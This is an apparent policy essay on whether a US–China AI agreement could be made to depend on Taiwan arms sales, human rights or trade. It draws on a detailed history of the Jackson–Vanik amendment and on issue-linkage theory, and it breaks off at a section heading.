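# Taiwan, human rights and trade as conditions on a US–China AI agreement

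## What linkage means and what an AI agreement with China could contain

Suppose the United States and China agree on rules for artificial intelligence, and a few months later the US government approves a large sale of weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Beijing, which objects to all such sales, might protest but keep following the AI rules, or it might stop following them until Washington withdrew the weapons. The present situation is similar. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI while an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion awaited Trump's approval. Trump had called the package a good "bargaining chip" after meeting Xi in May, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026).

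Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. Tactical linkage joins issues that are unrelated in substance, to gain leverage. China would be using it if it refused to report AI accidents until the United States stopped selling howitzers to Taiwan. Substantive linkage joins issues because the parties cannot settle one well without the other. For example, a limit on the computing power each country may use to build AI would be hard to write without some provision on chips, since chips supply the computing power and the United States already restricts their sale to China. The opposite policy, walling off, means negotiating and keeping an agreement on one issue whatever happens on the others.

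A condition is a demand that the other side must meet before an agreement can take effect or continue. A parallel demand comes up at the same time as an agreement, but the agreement does not depend on it. Press reports often fail to distinguish the two. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he urged him to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and also called for joint work on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Nothing in that account indicates that the AI work depends on Taiwan, so Xi's demand was parallel. Four Republican members of Congress also made a parallel demand when, according to CNA, they asked the administration to release the stalled arms before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

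Some commentators expect Trump to bargain Taiwan away for a trade deal. Chu and Julienne (2026), in *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump*, found no evidence that he intended to, and quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said in October 2025 that "no one is contemplating that". But they wrote in February, three months before the "bargaining chip" remark.

The president, Congress and Beijing can each link an AI agreement to other issues. The president decides when to send an arms sale forward and which chips to license, so he can offer or withhold either. Congress can write a demand into law, as it did in the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal tariffs to non-market economies that restricted emigration. Beijing can refuse to discuss one subject until it gets satisfaction on another, or it can change the subject, as it did at the first formal US–China talks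 on AI, in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

Taiwan's government does not take part in these meetings. Its deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said that Taiwan had an "urgent need" for the $14 billion package of US arms, but that its timing was "very much up to" Trump (NDTV, *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*, 2026).

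### Three sizes of AI agreement

An AI-only agreement is one whose text and duties concern only AI. It could be small or very large, and the effect of linkage probably depends on its size, so it helps to define three sizes first.

**Size (a) is an incident channel and an exchange of testing practice.** Each government would warn the other of a serious accident or attack involving AI, and experts would compare how they test new systems. Trump and Xi agreed to this much in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except in vocabulary. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for what most people call AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The exchange of testing practice was less settled. Treasury Secretary Scott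 Bessent said on November 10 that he expected it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because neither side gives up any system it is building, neither would lose much by suspending the arrangement, and either could easily do so in a dispute about something else.

**Size (b) is a set of shared rules on testing and use.** Each government would bind itself, its armed forces or its companies to the same rule, for instance that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on a first such rule in Peru in November 2024, when they committed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the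 two leaders had agreed on a broader rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that competition for the lead in AI would not affect this understanding.

The evidence for that second rule is thin so far, resting on Bessent's television interview. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi asked in general terms that AI remain under human control, and Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) found no binding AI agreement in Beijing's published summary. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on November 20 but gave neither their content nor a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants an agreement only between the US and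 China, but he has not yet explained them.

**Size (c) is a set of verified limits on training, or a mutual halt.** Training is the long computation that builds a model from data. The two governments could cap the computing power used in any one training run, or both could stop building more capable systems for a time. Each would need a way to check the other, such as inspecting data centres or counting chips. They have announced nothing of this size. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

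A larger agreement creates more opportunities for linkage. An American president can open a channel with China on his own authority, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and limits on private companies would probably need new law. Each vote gives legislators a chance to attach a demand. A larger agreement is also more likely to overlap with other disputes. Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, for example, so any system for counting those chips would have to account for its factories, and Taiwan would then bear directly on the agreement.

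### Taiwan

The Nationalist government of China lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan. Washington continued to recognise it as the government of all China until January 1979, when President Jimmy Carter recognised Beijing instead. American policy has since rested on documents that differ in legal force, and Washington and Beijing prefer to cite different ones.

Beijing cites the three communiqués, which are joint statements by the two governments. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. In the second, which took effect in January 1979, it recognised the People's Republic as China's sole legal government and again "acknowledged", without endorsing, the Chinese position on Taiwan. In the third, issued in August 1982, it said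 that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually. President Ronald Reagan filed a private memorandum at the time that made the reduction depend entirely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. This linkage was substantive because the threat to Taiwan determines how many weapons it needs.

Congress cites the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979, which is binding US law. Under the Act, as Chu and Julienne describe it, the United States is to provide Taiwan with defensive arms, maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, and treat any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means as a threat to peace in the region. The Act does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan. It directs the president and Congress to choose the arms "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan",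 which, on a plain reading, leaves little room for choosing them to please or punish Beijing. But it sets no amounts or deadlines, so a president can delay a sale by saying he is still considering it.

Reagan also gave Taipei the Six Assurances in July 1982, shortly before the third communiqué. He promised that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan, to consult Beijing on them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act; had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan; and would not mediate between Beijing and Taipei or press Taipei to negotiate. The assurances are policy, not statute, though Congress has endorsed them by resolution. If a president promised Xi in an AI agreement to delay an arms sale, that would be hard to reconcile with the assurance on consultation.

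A sale begins when Taiwan asks for equipment and the State and Defense Departments prepare an offer. They show it informally to the leaders of the two congressional committees on foreign affairs. For Taiwan, the Arms Export Control Act then requires the administration to formally notify Congress if the major equipment in the sale is worth $14 million or more. Congress has 30 days to pass a joint resolution against the sale, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Because the 30 days begin only when the administration sends the notification, Congress can use this procedure to oppose a sale but not to speed one up. Until the administration sends the notification for the $14 billion package, members who want the weapons delivered can do little except object or write a new law.

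China calls Taiwan its most sensitive diplomatic issue, demands an end to US arms sales to the island and has not given up the use of force. Taiwan's government says only the island's people can decide its future. Outlook India notes that Beijing has also sought a change in US wording, from the old "does not support" Taiwan independence to the stronger "opposes". By China's account, Trump used the old wording with Xi in Shenzhen. A president could concede the wording much faster than a missile sale, and without notifying Congress.

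### Human rights and trade

Former detainees, researchers and Western governments say that since about 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in China's north-west, have held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. They also say the authorities have forced many into labour and imposed birth control on women. The US State Department called this genocide in January 2021. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing denies the abuses. It describes the camps as vocational training centres meant to counter terrorism and extremism, and says all the trainees had finished their courses by the end of 2019.

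The complaint about Hong Kong is that Beijing broke its promise, made in a 1984 treaty with Britain, to leave the city a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997. Beijing imposed a national security law after the mass protests of 2019, and courts have since jailed opposition politicians and activists. Beijing replies that the law ended violent unrest and that the city is an internal Chinese affair. Congress responded to both cases with sanctions and import bans. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023) reports that these passed almost unanimously.

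Neither dispute has much to do with an incident channel. Xinjiang is relevant to rules on the use of AI, because police there have used facial recognition and software that flags people for detention, as Human Rights Watch documented in 2019. If an agreement of size (b) covered surveillance, an American demand about Xinjiang would be partly substantive.

The older trade complaints are about subsidies and forced technology transfer. American officials say that cheap state loans and grants let Chinese firms undersell foreign ones, and that foreign companies have had to hand over technology to Chinese partners to enter the market. The Chinese government replies that the United States subsidises its own industries, including chipmaking, and that a 2019 Chinese law forbids officials from forcing such transfers.

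Several tariffs can apply to the same goods. The base is the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rate, the ordinary tariff that a country gives most of its trading partners; the term in US law since 1998 has been "normal trade relations". In May 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), the United States also charged duties on Chinese goods over unfair practices, national security and fentanyl, plus a further 10%. The tariffs have changed since then. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two countries now have a truce that runs to January 10, 2027.

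China's strongest lever is its control of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and weapons. It refines most of the world's supply, and it agreed to lift its export controls on them in the deal that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes. The American lever is chips. Bessent said that the best chip Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and on November 16 the Commerce Department restricted their access to advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026). Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump three days later, but this is only weak evidence that AI talks can be kept separate from other disputes, since talking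 required no concession from him.

### How Congress can attach a demand

Congress has five main tools.

- A statutory condition is a provision of law that withholds something, such as a tariff rate or the money to carry out an agreement, until another government meets a stated demand.
- A waiver lets the president set the condition aside, often for a year at a time, and each renewal gives opponents a fresh occasion to object.
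- A certification is the president's formal statement to Congress that the other government has met the condition.
- A hold stops money or weapons, either because Congress forbids agencies to spend on a purpose or because senior committee members delay an arms sale during the informal review.
- A non-binding resolution puts the opinion of one or both chambers on record and obliges nobody.

Demands on China pass easily in Congress. Chivvis and Miller found that most China bills that reached a vote did so with little or no debate, partly because staff settle the wording beforehand. In February 2026 the House voted 395 to 2 for the PROTECT Taiwan Act, which would shut China out of international financial bodies if it threatened Taiwan. But a House vote alone does not make the bill law. Non-binding measures can also have some effect. The Taiwan Travel Act of 2018 only encouraged official visits,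 and two years later the US health secretary went to Taipei.

Most of these tools would not affect an incident channel, because it needs no vote and hardly any money, but a ban on spending could. Since 2011 Congress has barred the space agency NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral work with China unless a law authorises it or the agency certifies that the work is safe. Later versions of the ban also require the agency to certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with Chinese officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses.

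## The Jackson–Vanik amendment and the Soviet trade agreement, 1969–1975

President Richard Nixon adopted linkage two weeks after he took office. On February 4, 1969, he sent identical letters on relations with the Soviet Union to his secretaries of defense and state. The letters appear in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. Nixon thought the main disputes between the two countries were connected, and that Soviet leaders should not expect cooperation on one subject while they exploited tension on another. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, therefore held back things the Soviets wanted, including the start of strategic arms talks, while they sought Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War.

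Kissinger testified in the Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974) that commercial talks with the Soviet Union began only after it had shown more restraint abroad. In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement in which each promised the other most-favored-nation (MFN) tariffs. The Soviet Union also agreed to repay $722 million for American supplies from the Second World War, but made most of the payments depend on getting MFN status.

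Nixon could not grant the Soviet Union most-favored-nation status alone. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005), a survey for Congress's research service, explains that Congress had required the president to suspend that status for communist countries in 1951, and that only a new law could restore it. The part of the trade agreement that Moscow most needed therefore required a vote in Congress.

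### The exit tax and Jackson's coalition

In August 1972, during the trade talks, the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants for their schooling. The fee rose with the level of education and fell with the years since graduation. A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles, roughly seven years of average pay. Officials called this repayment for free higher education. The fee applied to anyone leaving for a non-socialist country, but most who wanted to leave were Jews hoping to reach Israel or the United States.

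The tax could have applied to only a minority of emigrants. A KGB study found that just 13% of those who had left in the first wave had a college education, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. The Soviet leadership had assumed that most were educated people from the big cities.

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio, both Democrats, introduced their proposal in early October 1972, about two weeks before the trade agreement was signed. Vanik had 289 co-sponsors in a House of 435 members, and the House backed him by four to one in December 1973, according to the Jewish news agency JTA's *An Historic Understanding Is Reached on Soviet Emigration Practices*. Jewish organisations, trade unions, conservatives who distrusted détente (the easing of tension with Moscow) and liberals who cared about human rights all supported the amendment.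 So did Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and Soviet dissident, in an open letter to Congress. Jackson was also preparing to run for president. Some of the amendment's supporters disliked the trade agreement for other reasons, and would probably not have minded if the amendment sank it.

Moscow soon stopped collecting the tax, in late 1972 according to Pregelj and in 1973 according to Kissinger. The tax had prompted the sponsors' proposal, but they continued to pursue it because by then they wanted the Soviet government to allow emigration generally.

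### How section 402 works

President Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law on January 3, 1975, as section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974. It covers "nonmarket economy" countries, a term that Congress left undefined. In practice, the amendment applied to the communist countries that lacked MFN status on that day. Poland and Yugoslavia already had MFN status, so it did not apply to them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, goods from a country that restricts emigration do not qualify for MFN tariffs. The country also cannot take part in US government programmes that offer credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees, and the president may not conclude a commercial agreement with it.

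The statute lists three kinds of restriction, any one of which is enough:

- denying citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
- charging more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents needed for it;
- imposing more than a nominal tax, fine or fee on a citizen because he wants to emigrate.

The second and third provisions targeted measures like the exit tax. The first was much broader, since the Soviet Union required official permission to leave and often refused it. Section 402 opens with a reference to fundamental human rights, but Pregelj points out that its operative parts cover only emigration. A government could jail dissidents and still meet the requirements if it allowed people to emigrate.

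A country can regain the benefits in two ways. The president can report to Congress every six months that the country is complying fully, or he can waive the requirement. To do so, he must tell Congress that the waiver will substantially promote free emigration, and that he has received assurances that the country's practices will from then on lead substantially to that goal. The second statement caused the trouble in 1974, because the foreign government has to let an American president announce that it has made him a promise about its own citizens.

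The authority to grant waivers first lasted 18 months. Since then, the president has had to request its renewal each year, at least 30 days before it expires on July 3, and give reasons for each country concerned. Under Jackson's original plan, both houses had to approve the first extension, and either house could block a later one by majority vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overrule a president in that way. Since 1990 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of a waiver may need two-thirds of both houses. When Pregelj wrote in 2005, opponents had never blocked a waiver.

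To get lower tariffs, a country must pass the emigration test and also have a trade agreement with the United States, which Congress normally has to approve.

### The letters of October 1974

The version the House passed had no waiver. Kissinger, secretary of state since 1973, spent much of 1974 trying to get one. That spring he began meeting Jackson and two other senators, Abraham Ribicoff and Jacob Javits. The Soviet government regarded emigration as a domestic matter and would not sign an agreement on it, so the four men agreed that Kissinger would ask Soviet leaders to explain their practices, then pass on the explanations in a letter that the US government would stand behind. He discussed emigration with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in Geneva, Cyprus and Moscow between April and July.

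Jackson bargained with Kissinger over the wording during these months and did not talk to the Soviet side. "We purposely avoided negotiating with the Russians," he said in JTA's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Ford that Jackson wanted a fuller list of what Soviet officials must stop doing, and insisted especially that they stop using parental consent to keep people from emigrating.

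*Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains the letters that Kissinger and Jackson exchanged on October 18. Kissinger wrote that Soviet representatives had given assurances that officials would not punish applicants, for instance by having them dismissed or demoted. Under the assurances, officials would also process applications in order and without discrimination, treat hardship cases sympathetically and keep the exit tax suspended. Kissinger gave no number, but wrote that he assumed emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants.

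In his reply, Jackson said he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard of initial compliance, over 70% more than the number of people who had left in 1973. He also expected people with access to secrets to become eligible within three years. Kissinger had written only that such understandings would be "among the considerations" when the president decided on a waiver. The letters allowed Jackson to claim a standard while Kissinger could deny that Moscow had accepted one.

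This might have worked if both men had kept quiet about it, but Jackson published the letters the same day. In *Statement by Senator Henry M. Jackson Announcing Agreement on Trade and Emigration*, Jackson (1974) said that Ford had agreed to the 60,000 figure as a minimum standard. Jackson said it was "not a quota" and predicted that the real number would be higher, because more than 130,000 people were already waiting.

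Three days later the White House stated that the Soviet assurances contained no specific numbers. By then Jackson's aide Richard Perle had heard, through American business executives, that Moscow would have to repudiate the arrangement because of the references to numbers. Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1974), a close adviser to Kissinger, reported to him in *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State* that Perle had warned that Jackson would respond by publishing a list of 120,000 known applicants. Sonnenfeldt had told Perle that he was shocked by how Jackson's office had presented the agreement.

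In a letter he gave Kissinger in Moscow on October 26, Gromyko complained that the exchange had created a "distorted impression" and denied that his government had given any assurances on easing emigration, according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. Kissinger kept the letter private. On December 3 he told the Senate Finance Committee that if he claimed a formal agreement existed, Moscow would immediately deny it. But he also said that Soviet leaders had repeated the points in his own letter, most recently at the Vladivostok summit in November. If so, they objected more to making the bargain public than to its terms. The only evidence here that they repeated those points is Kissinger's word, and he wanted the bill to pass.

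The Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter on December 18. Kissinger learned of it over breakfast with the Soviet ambassador and complained that Moscow should have warned him. The State Department (1974) replied that the understandings had not changed and repeated that nobody had agreed on emigration numbers. Congress passed the Trade Act two days later.

### The cap on credits and the Soviet refusal

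Moscow wanted American loans as well as lower tariffs. Its exports to the United States were mostly raw materials, which faced low duties anyway, and it hoped to borrow billions of dollars to develop oil and gas in Siberia. Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois added a limit on that borrowing to a separate bill on the Export-Import Bank, the government lender that finances American exports. The bank could lend the Soviet Union no more than $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more, according to JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. The Finance Committee counted $851.2 million in US loans and credits to the Soviet Union in the previous year alone.

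After Ford signed the Trade Act, American officials asked Moscow about exchanging the notices that would bring the 1972 agreement into force, but Moscow refused, according to a draft statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975). On January 14, 1975, Kissinger announced that the Soviet government "cannot accept a trading relationship" on the terms of the new legislation, according to the US statement quoted alongside the reprinted Kissinger–Jackson letters in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States* (Kissinger and Jackson, 1975). Moscow later also stopped its wartime debt payments because Washington had not met the condition attached to them.

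Jackson blamed the cap on credits for the collapse of the trade agreement. In JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, he said the Soviets had wanted a massive infusion of American credit and Congress was unwilling to grant it. This explanation suited him because it cleared his own amendment. The leaders of American Jewish organisations, who had supported the amendment, were more tentative. According to JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed*, they suggested that the credit limits, the shorter duration of the Trade Act and politics inside the Kremlin might all have been significant.

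The dates best fit an explanation that combines the emigration terms and the credit limit. Gromyko rejected the emigration terms in a letter in October, before Congress had finished work on the credit limit, so the limit cannot have been his only objection. But Moscow kept the letter private for more than seven weeks and published it only as Congress was completing both laws. It might have tolerated an embarrassing condition in return for large loans, but it had less reason to do so for low tariffs on goods it hardly sold.

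### Did the amendment help people leave?

Kissinger thought the Jackson–Vanik amendment harmed the people it was meant to help. He accepted linkage in principle and had practised it for years. He told the Finance Committee that the United States had a right, even a duty, to ask for something in return for trade concessions. But he knew of very few cases in which governments had bargained over how one of them treated its own citizens, and he argued that a powerful state would not tolerate constant efforts to portray it as yielding to pressure. He thought private requests had worked better. Emigration had risen from 400 in 1968 to about 33,500 in 1973, and Moscow had suspended the exit tax.

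Kissinger went further in a speech in San Francisco in February 1976, saying that Congress had acted "without subtlety or understanding of Soviet politics". He said it had deprived the United States of economic levers and "sharply reduced" emigration, and that other industrial countries had supplied the credit and technology instead. JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law* reported the speech.

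Jackson replied that the United States should use its economic power for human rights. He also disputed how much the country had given up, as he expected ordinary commerce to grow without the agreement, which he thought the Soviets had valued mainly for subsidised American capital, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*.

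Many refuseniks, Jews whom Soviet officials had refused permission to leave, supported Jackson. *Soviet rejection of the Trade Bill* (Shindler, 1975) reports that just after the trade agreement collapsed, Alexander Lerner, a leading activist in Moscow, told a meeting in his flat that emigration would continue and that he did not expect the Kremlin to take revenge. Natan Sharansky, who spent nine years in Soviet custody before his release in 1986, has defended the amendment ever since. He argues that it penalised Soviet leaders for holding people against their will, which quiet diplomacy had not done.

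The table uses yearly figures compiled by the demographer Mark Tolts in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2021), with the destinations added together to give totals. The figures count Jews and their relatives, in thousands. For 1989, "elsewhere" means the United States and Germany only.

| Year | To Israel | Elsewhere | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 13.05 | Brezhnev relaxes emigration quotas |
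| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.25 | 31.65 | Exit tax; US–Soviet trade agreement |
| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 | Arab–Israeli war; House votes for the amendment |
| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 | Section 402 becomes law; Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 | SALT II arms treaty signed; Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
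| 1980 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 21.5 | US grain embargo and Olympic boycott |
| 1981 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 9.5 | |
| 1982 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | |
| 1983 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| 1984 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | |
| 1985 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.15 | Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| 1987 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | |
| 1988 | 2.2 | 16.8 | 19.0 | |
| 1989 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 69.5 | Bush offers a waiver in return for an emigration law |

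The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American advocacy group, kept its own count, and the two counts agree closely. Its total for 1989 was 71,196, according to JTA's *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*.

These figures only partly support Kissinger. Emigration fell by 36% in 1975, the year the law took effect and the trade agreement collapsed, but it had already fallen by 41% in 1974, before Congress passed the law. The 1974 fall was entirely among people going to Israel, whose number halved while the number going elsewhere more than doubled. All of them left on Israeli visas, so Soviet officials could not easily have cut one group and let the other grow. More likely, fewer Jews wanted to move to Israel after the war of October 1973. Kissinger told the senators in December 1974 that he could only speculate about the decline and that fewer people might have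 chosen to apply, though by 1976 he was much more certain.

Section 402 applied to the Soviet Union without a waiver from 1975 to 1989, yet emigration nearly quadrupled between 1975 and 1979, fell by 98% by 1986, and reached a new high in 1989. The amendment cannot explain these changes by itself, though it may have combined with other factors. Its supporters credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, and Soviet leaders might have let more people go in 1978 and 1979 because they hoped to earn a waiver. But those were also the last years of the SALT II negotiations, which gave Moscow another reason to please Washington.

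Détente fits the overall pattern better, since emigration was high when relations were good and almost stopped in the early 1980s. The timing of the collapse is awkward for this explanation, though. According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the National Conference's researchers concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979, before the December invasion of Afghanistan that is usually linked to the collapse.

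Soviet domestic policy probably affected emigration most at the beginning and the end. Leonid Brezhnev relaxed the quotas in 1971, a year before Jackson proposed his amendment, and the final rise came with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. About 400,000 people left in 1990 and 1991, according to Tolts. President George H. W. Bush first waived section 402 for the Soviet Union on December 29, 1990, after much of this emigration had taken place. The amendment still gave Bush leverage. He had asked for a law protecting the right to leave, and the Soviet parliament passed one in May 1991. The amendment seems to deserve some credit for that law, though the Soviet government already wanted to reform.

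### Repeal for Russia in 2012

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but Congress kept Russia under section 402 for another 21 years. American presidents gave Russia waivers from 1992 and certified in 1994 that it was complying fully, so its exporters paid normal tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing Jackson-Vanik Amendment* gives several reasons unrelated to emigration why Congress declined to release Russia. Pregelj found that opponents of the yearly renewals for China similarly came to raise issues other than emigration, namely weapons sales, the trade deficit and the exchange rate.

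In January 2012, as Russia prepared to join the World Trade Organization, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the country would not honour its membership commitments to the United States while the Jackson–Vanik amendment remained in force (The Moscow Times, 2012). This gave American exporters a reason to want repeal. The House voted for it by 365 to 43 in November and the Senate by 92 to 4 in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties*.

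Congress attached a new human rights measure, the Magnitsky Act, to the repeal. The act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians responsible for the detention and death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of fraud. Russia's tariff status no longer depended on its conduct, so the act was not a condition like section 402, but Russia still retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. Section 402 remains law for some other current and former nonmarket economies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023).

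### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel is that Nixon had promised something only Congress could deliver, and members used their vote to add a demand. Congress could do the same with a cap on training AI models, but not with an incident channel, which needs no vote.

The quarrel over assurances could also recur if Congress required the president to certify each year, as a condition of continuing an AI agreement, that Beijing had given assurances on Taiwan or Xinjiang. Beijing calls both internal affairs, as Moscow did with emigration. It might make some concession in private, but the certification would make it public, and any member of Congress could then claim credit for it or announce a stricter standard. Moscow could easily let a few thousand more families leave without changing its official position, but it is hard to think of a similarly small, countable concession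 that Beijing could make on Taiwan.

The comparison is much weaker on leverage. Jackson and Vanik withheld lower tariffs and loans that Moscow wanted and Washington could do without. When Moscow refused, the United States lost some trade and influence, but the restrictions that remained were on Soviet goods. An AI agreement would bind both sides. If Congress made American participation in a training limit depend on China's conduct in Xinjiang, and Beijing refused, the United States would lose the limit it had negotiated on Chinese developers. The threat would give Washington leverage only if Beijing wanted the limit more than Washington did. Jake Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see such proposals as traps suggests that at least some of them would be glad to lose the limit.

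Chips are a better match for the tariffs and loans of 1974, because China wants to buy them and the United States can refuse to license them without giving up any protection against Chinese AI. A law that withheld chip licences until Beijing met a human rights demand would work much as section 402 did. Kissinger's complaint about other suppliers would also apply, since Chinese chipmakers would have more customers at home.

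There is also less time to reach an AI agreement. The Soviet Union passed its emigration law in 1991, sixteen years after the Trade Act was signed, and the right to leave was still valuable. A limit on training AI models would be far less useful after such a delay, because developers would already have built many of the systems it was meant to prevent.

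## When joining issues helps a negotiation and when it wrecks it: theory since 1979

A few years before the quarrel over Soviet emigration, Nixon used linkage successfully on Japan. He wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and Japan wanted to regain Okinawa, which the United States had held since 1945. By the end of 1971 the two governments had agreed on both. Yet Nixon and Kissinger refused to put similar pressure on Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong, whose textiles were hurting the same American mills. In the late 1970s economists and political scientists began to look for general reasons why governments link issues in some negotiations but not others, and why linkage sometimes fails.

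### Linkage as trade between governments

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) argued that linkage could rest on mutual interest. They saw most of the linkages in the news at the time as attempts to extend bargaining power from one issue to another. Their argument drew on the economic theory of exchange, in which people trade because each values what he receives more than what he gives up. Governments can trade concessions for the same reason.

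Suppose a fishing limit is worth +5 to country A and −2 to country B, while new airline routes are worth −2 to A and +5 to B. B would refuse the fishing limit alone and A would refuse the routes alone, but each gains 3 if they accept both. A could instead pay B to accept the fishing limit, though governments are usually more willing to trade concessions than money. But a package takes longer to negotiate and needs more experts. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers on linkage stressed these transaction costs.

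Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something the negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or destroy that zone. Such a change can let a powerful party take more for itself without making anyone else better off. Sebenius warned that negotiators may not foresee how the issues will affect each other.

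In *The Politics of Linkage* (1980), Arthur Stein distinguished between coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. He used simple games in which two states have two choices each, which Sebenius thought too restrictive. They would be too restrictive for an AI agreement, since the two governments could cap training at many different levels and Congress might have to approve the deal.

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, asked why governments come to see issues as connected. He thought that governments redefine their interests as knowledge changes, and link different issues as a result. Chips, for example, belong in a discussion of AI limits because researchers found that more computing power tends to produce more capable models, but a diplomat in 1980 would have had no reason to connect the two.

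People can disagree about whether issues are really connected. From 1973 to 1982, governments negotiated shipping, fishing and seabed mining together in the Law of the Sea talks. Haas called this "premature" packaging by weak states and thought the subjects had little in common except that they were on or under water. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), quotes Haas's view and rejects it outright. American and Chinese officials could disagree in the same way about whether export controls belonged in the 2024 talks in Switzerland.

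### A worked example

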